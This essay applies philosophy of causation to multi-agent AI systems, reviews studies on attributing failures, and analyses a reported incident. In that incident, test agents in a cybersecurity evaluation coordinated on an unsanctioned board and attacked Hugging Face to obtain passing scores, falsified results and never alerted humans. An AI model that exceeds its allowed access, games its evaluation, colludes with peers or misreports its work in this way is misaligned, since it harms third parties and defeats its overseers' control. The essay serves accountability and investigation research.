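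Refusals like those of the human actors help make Hart and Honoré's principle plausible. A requester who needs another person's cooperation can't count on getting it, and the plan may fail if that person refuses. A machine that almost always complies offers no such check. In Feinberg's terms the trigger is very light, but a requester who knows this and relies on it is like someone who consciously exploits another's obedience. Such a requester has less excuse than the manager who left the tank to a worker with a conscience.

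## Tracing intentions in systems of AI agents

A machine that nearly always complies is probably trying to do whatever someone last asked of it. Knowing this makes its intentions easy to trace when one person instructs one machine, but helps much less when hundreds of agents send each other requests, answers and discoveries. The agents discussed here run on language models. A program gives the model its instructions, the latest messages and the result of its last action, then carries out the action the model chooses and repeats the process.

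Tracing an intention in a system of AI agents requires a record of who did what and in what order, a model of how messages change goals, and a way to recognize what an agent intends. The record is the easiest to get, because these agents communicate in text and act through software, so a developer can log almost everything. Many systems also let only one agent act at a time, which matches an assumption in the logics of action histories.

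Nobody has an account of how messages change a language model's goals that is as exact as Rostamigiv and Khan's rule for requests. A message becomes part of the text the model works from, and its effect depends on the rest of that text and on the model's training. But an AI agent, unlike a rifleman, can be copied, so one can test a message's effect by restarting a copy from just before the message arrived, leaving the message out, and seeing what the copy does.

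A language model also has no list of ranked goals to inspect. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a *chain of thought*, and they often mention what they are trying to achieve. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't resolve Davidson's difficulty that an agent may have a reason, and even state it, yet act for a different one. Researchers therefore also try to infer intentions from behaviour.

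### Inferring intentions from behaviour

In 2024, Ward and colleagues used their definition, which relies on the agent's utilities, to infer the intentions of language models and of agents trained by trial and error. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't assume the agent is rational.

The first example is a house where the weather and a heater both affect the room's temperature, and nothing in the causal model connects the weather to the heater. In the data, however, the heater is on whenever the weather is cold and off when it is warm, and the room is always comfortable. Either the model lacks an arrow from weather to heater, or somebody is adjusting the heater.

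Compagno and Zennaro represent the second possibility with two linked copies of the model. One copy describes what would have happened if nobody had intervened, and the other describes what did happen. They call the link an *intentional intervention*. With H\* for the heater's actual setting and T for the temperature the room would have had without the agent:

H\* = f(T)

Here f might be "turn the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold". Cold weather lowers T, and a low T makes the agent turn the heater on, which explains the pattern in the data.

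The second example is about finding out what an agent wants. Smoking causes both pleasure and tar in the lungs. If people smoke for pleasure, changing how much pleasure smoking gives them will change how much they smoke, while changing how much tar it leaves will not. This test resembles the earlier one of asking what an agent would do if an outcome were certain anyway, but an investigator can run this one as an experiment without knowing the agent's utilities.

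Compagno and Zennaro prove that the method works for these two simple structures and illustrate it with simulated data. They assume that the agent knows how the system works, acts on one variable with one goal, and acts before its circumstances change. They note that an agent can intervene without leaving an unexpected pattern, so the lack of one doesn't rule out an intervention. An unexpected pattern also doesn't prove much about minds, since a thermostat would produce the same data as a person operating the heater. Their procedure finds a goal by testing every combination of the action's effects, which would be impractical for actions with hundreds of effects.

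The method has a further obstacle to tracing an intention back to a request, because Compagno and Zennaro deliberately avoid making the intention a variable. In their models, the intention is the link between the two copies, so it cannot be an effect of anything. They argue that an intention variable would create a loop in which the temperature affects the intention, the intention affects the heater, and the heater affects the temperature. The earlier variable G for the worker's intention avoided such a loop because it depended on the manager's request and not on the state of the gate.

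One could get around this by running the test twice, once before the manager's request and once after. Suppose that before the request, the worker does the same thing whether or not the gate would otherwise stay open, but after it, he goes to lock the gate only if it would otherwise stay open. The request has then changed the function f, which is how this framework defines giving him an intention.

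Agents may also need to recognize each other's intentions while they work. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inferring Latent Intentions* with a six-player word game. Five players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word in one sentence without lying, and then everyone votes to eliminate a suspect.

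Quan and colleagues compared three kinds of player. The first reasoned directly from the descriptions, the second guessed each player's role first, and the third also guessed roles but checked its guesses with a theorem prover. The players with the theorem prover did best, winning 17.08% of their games as the spy. Based on the reported improvements, players that only guessed roles won about 14%, and players that reasoned directly from the descriptions won about 10%.

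This is weak evidence about recognizing intentions in general. The game has only two roles, lying is against the rules, and a spy wins partly by blending in. The models, such as GPT-4o, are also much weaker than current ones. Still, the result suggests that an agent judges others better when it has to state a guess about what they are trying to do before drawing conclusions.

### Which agent made the mistake?

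Developers more often want to know which agent is to blame for a failure than what any agent intended. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for assigning this blame. They collected logs from 127 teams of agents that had failed to answer questions requiring research on the web or in files, and three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

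This definition is a version of the but-for test. A mistake is *decisive* if correcting it would have turned failure into success. In this hypothetical, the steps before the mistake stay the same and the later steps change "to ensure correctness". If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause.

Taken literally, this definition gives too much weight to early mistakes. If one agent makes a harmless slip at step 2 and another agent ruins the task at step 9, correcting step 2 and everything after it produces a success, so the slip counts as the cause. The experts avoided this by looking for the most serious mistake, but that required judgement. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers, and the work took them 84 hours in total.

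Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o and asked it to find the same agents and steps. The table shows its accuracy averaged over two kinds of team, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Names the right agent | Names the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read step by step and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
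| Repeatedly choose the half of the log with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model compare agents but not find the exact step, a task on which it did worse than guessing. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. These results are a 2025 baseline and provide little evidence about what current models can do.

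The methods did better at identifying which agent in a team failed most often. All three did so correctly when Zhang and colleagues combined the results for one team over many failures. A developer can use such combined results to decide which agent to improve, but not to determine what caused a particular failure.

A mistake is also different from an intention that someone else caused. If a planning agent tells a coding agent to use the wrong method and the coding agent does so perfectly, the explanation is the instruction, not a mistake by the coding agent. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies failures of this kind in teams of agents that write software, where agents pass each other requirements, designs and lists of steps before any of them writes code.

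In the example, the team has to write a sorting program that keeps equal items in their original order. The design calls for quicksort, which doesn't guarantee this, and the implementation steps spell out quicksort in detail. Changing the design fixes the program, but changing only the steps may not, because the design still calls for quicksort. The design functions as a request here, although nobody phrased it as one.

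Lyu and colleagues examined 100 failures of MetaGPT, a widely used team of AI agents, and traced 83 to flawed documents of this kind. Correcting the documents by hand fixed 78 of the 83. When the researchers asked language models to find the documents responsible, the best model, GPT-4o, was right 41% of the time. The researchers suspect that the models often pick documents that tend to accompany failures without causing them.

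Their alternative is to experiment, using Halpern's definition of an actual cause as a guide. They divide the documents into 12 features, such as the programming language and the implementation approach. Starting from a run that succeeded, they replace one or more features with plausible but wrong versions and run the team again. They look for the smallest combinations that make the program fail, then score each feature:

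importance of a feature = the average, over all problems, of the sum of (1/size)² for each such combination that contains it

A feature that can ruin the program on its own adds 1 to the sum for that problem, and a feature that can do so only together with one other adds 1/4. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would give 1/2 in the second case, so this score gives joint causes less weight than theirs does. The resulting rankings correlated well with those of human experts (0.76 to 0.91). Improving the three highest-ranked features repaired 73.6% of failures.

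The experiments also show why looking for a single faulty message isn't enough. In 78.8% of cases, changing the programming language made the program fail only if another feature changed too. Each document could look reasonable on its own but be incompatible with the others.

The method has two limits as a way to trace intentions. It ranks the features that successful runs depend on, but does not identify what caused a particular failure. It also uses only the final version of each document, because agents revise each other's work and the revisions would put loops in the causal graph. An investigator who wants to know which agent persuaded the designer to switch to quicksort would also need the earlier versions.

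### Why 700 agents joined an attack

A much larger case shows how much investigators can learn from records alone. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examines why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

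The investigators could usually identify who had sent a message. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action that had posted the message in 93 cases and the likely sender in another six.

They then used AI agents to analyse the reasoning of 100 attackers who had joined in the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
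| To learn about the program that would score the test, or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or access | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the group had divided it up | 25 |
| To restart the software they were being tested on | 25 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

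The analysis found that only a quarter of the decisions to join resulted from an assignment. Most of these agents already wanted to pass the test and came to see the attack as a way to do it. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent showed that an attack could work. In Rostamigiv and Khan's logic, the agents were mostly responding to an "inform" rather than a "request", like the drone that learned of the storm. An investigator who searched the board only for orders would have missed most of what drew agents into the attack.

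The original goal came from OpenAI, which had set the test. But OpenAI had also told the agents to use only one specified approach, and the test's creators estimate that this made 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible, which they had not intended. In Khan and Lespérance's model, a goal becomes inactive when the agent knows it to be impossible. Many of these agents did conclude that their tasks were impossible, but kept looking for another way to get a passing score. The instructions expressed the goal "solve this task as instructed", which these agents had abandoned if they ever held it. Their continued search fits a different goal, "get a passing score".

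The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That suggests a third kind of influence, in which other agents made joining seem normal to this one without asking it to join or telling it anything useful.

In a few cases, the transcripts show one message changing one agent's mind. An agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data and asked the board for its consent. Another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first gave up the idea, citing the objection. In another case, an agent had promised to risk its own test result in an experiment that might help the group, but then hesitated. A second agent pressed it to keep its word. The first reasoned that fairness and the value to the others outweighed its own chances, and decided to go ahead. These cases are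 close to ideal evidence for causal analysis because the transcripts contain the agent's intention before the message, the message, and the intention afterwards.

Other links are less certain. The search that eventually gave the attackers a way in seems to have begun with the board's founder, an agent that had posted about wanting a restricted dataset. About a day later, a second agent took up the search and succeeded. But in its reasoning, the second agent mentioned having to report to a third, so METR thinks the third agent probably gave it the assignment. If the third agent was passing on the founder's appeal, the two messages form a chain. If the second agent had already started searching because of the founder's post, the assignment came too late to cause its intention. If it read both messages together and either would have been enough, its intention was over-determined. Deciding between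 these possibilities would require knowing when the second agent read each message and what it intended at the time.

### What the records could not show

METR could not get exact times for most actions, so it estimated them from occasional clues, such as an agent checking the date. In a check against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough for a history of the attack, but not always for telling which of two messages an agent read first, because dozens of agents posted over a thousand messages in a few hours.

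The records were also incomplete and partly false. Some agents communicated outside the transcripts, and most transcripts had small gaps. Agents had falsified results in at least 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small and obvious tests of whether they could. METR cannot rule out subtler falsification.

The board did not verify who was posting, and one agent admitted that it had accidentally used another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, a tiny share of the total.

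Nobody could read all this material in the time available, so METR relied on AI agents to do most of the analysis. These analysts made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and METR did not have time to check the table of reasons carefully. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and an analyst that accepts an agent's own account of its motives can't test whether those motives caused the action. The 100 agents all joined in one busy hour, so agents that joined earlier or later may have had different reasons.

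The most serious gap is that the investigators could not run the agents again. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away after the incident. METR's analysts scored messages from 1 to 5 by how much each seemed to change what its reader did. These scores are estimates of but-for causation based on reading, and no experiment confirmed them.

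METR also could not say how far the agents were already disposed to join. One researcher noted that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they treated strangers' messages as instructions. The investigation did not cover what in training might have caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Training plays the same role here as the worker's grudge in the example of the gate. If an investigator treats it as a candidate cause rather than as background, the developer becomes part of the explanation.

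### Naming the message that gave an agent its goal

These gaps suggest which records an investigator would need.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Every message, with a verified sender | Who made the request or passed on the information? |
| When each agent read each message | Did the message arrive before the intention? |
| The agent's reasoning before and after reading | When did the intention begin, and did the agent mention the message? |
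| Actions logged where the agent cannot alter them | What did the agent actually do? |
| A saved copy of the model and of the agent's state at that moment | Would the agent have formed the intention anyway? |
| The agent's standing instructions and training history | Was it already disposed to do this? |

The first three are enough to list the candidate causes, which are the messages the agent read shortly before its intention appeared. Choosing between them requires the saved copy. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose an investigator restarts an agent 200 times from just before it read a certain message, and the agent joins the attack in 90 of the 100 runs with the message and in 20 of the 100 without it. If the message never deters an agent from joining, the chance that it made the difference in the actual case is (90 − 20)/90,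 or about 78%. The degree to which Chockler and Halpern's farmer was to blame for the neighbour's cold is calculated in the same way.

On a busy board, a copy of the agent that misses one message may read a repetition of it two minutes later and join anyway, so the original message will seem to have made no difference. Following Halpern's definition, the investigator can keep the repetition unread, as it actually was when the intention began. If the agent read two messages together and either would have been enough, the investigator has to remove both.

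The experimenter must also decide what the other agents do in the rerun. Keeping their messages exactly as recorded isolates the effect of one message on one agent. Letting those agents respond to the change also captures indirect effects, but requires running the whole system again. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credit, even without any reruns of this kind.

Developers could make intentions easier to trace by having agents keep an explicit list of their goals and record the message that led to each new one. Winikoff and colleagues' method already uses such a record for programs with explicit plans. A language model might still make incorrect entries, so an investigator would have to check some of them by rerunning the agent.

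### A chain with several ends

Even perfect records might not lead to a single agent that started everything. An agent that joined because it read that the attack could work was relying on another agent's discovery. That other agent had been searching because of an assignment, the founder's post, or both. The founder had set up the board because it was stuck on an impossible task. That task came from the people who designed the test, and the agents' willingness to cooperate may have come from the people who trained them. Rostamigiv and Khan's recursion therefore stops in several places.

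The founder is not obviously to blame for the attack. Another board had been active for about five hours before the founder's, and some agents were already using it to discuss how to cheat on the test. If the founder had never posted, the others might have gathered on that board and attacked anyway. The founder's post would then fail the but-for test for the attack as a whole, even though it was part of the actual history that led to it.

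The agents also do not form a neat hierarchy. One coordinator handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that originated with it, but it was not one of the main organizers of the attack. Agents that took assignments also gave assignments to their peers, and a few traded favours, each helping because the other had promised to help. One can order the messages by time, but the same agents repeatedly appear as both requesters and actors, so the question of which agent was in charge may have no answer even when the cause of every message is known.

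The bigger problem for accountability is that nobody on the board could answer for an order. An agent whose run has ended can't explain itself or face a sanction, and most of the important coordinators stopped running on 12 July. While they were active, agents treated the board itself as an authority, asking it for permission and reporting problems to it. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

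A causal chain can show which people contributed to the attack, but not which of them must answer for it. Someone has to decide that beforehand, for example by making a named person accountable for each group of agents and for what those agents ask others to do. An investigator could then trace a message to the agent that sent it and from there to the person who must explain it, even if several chains lead to several people.
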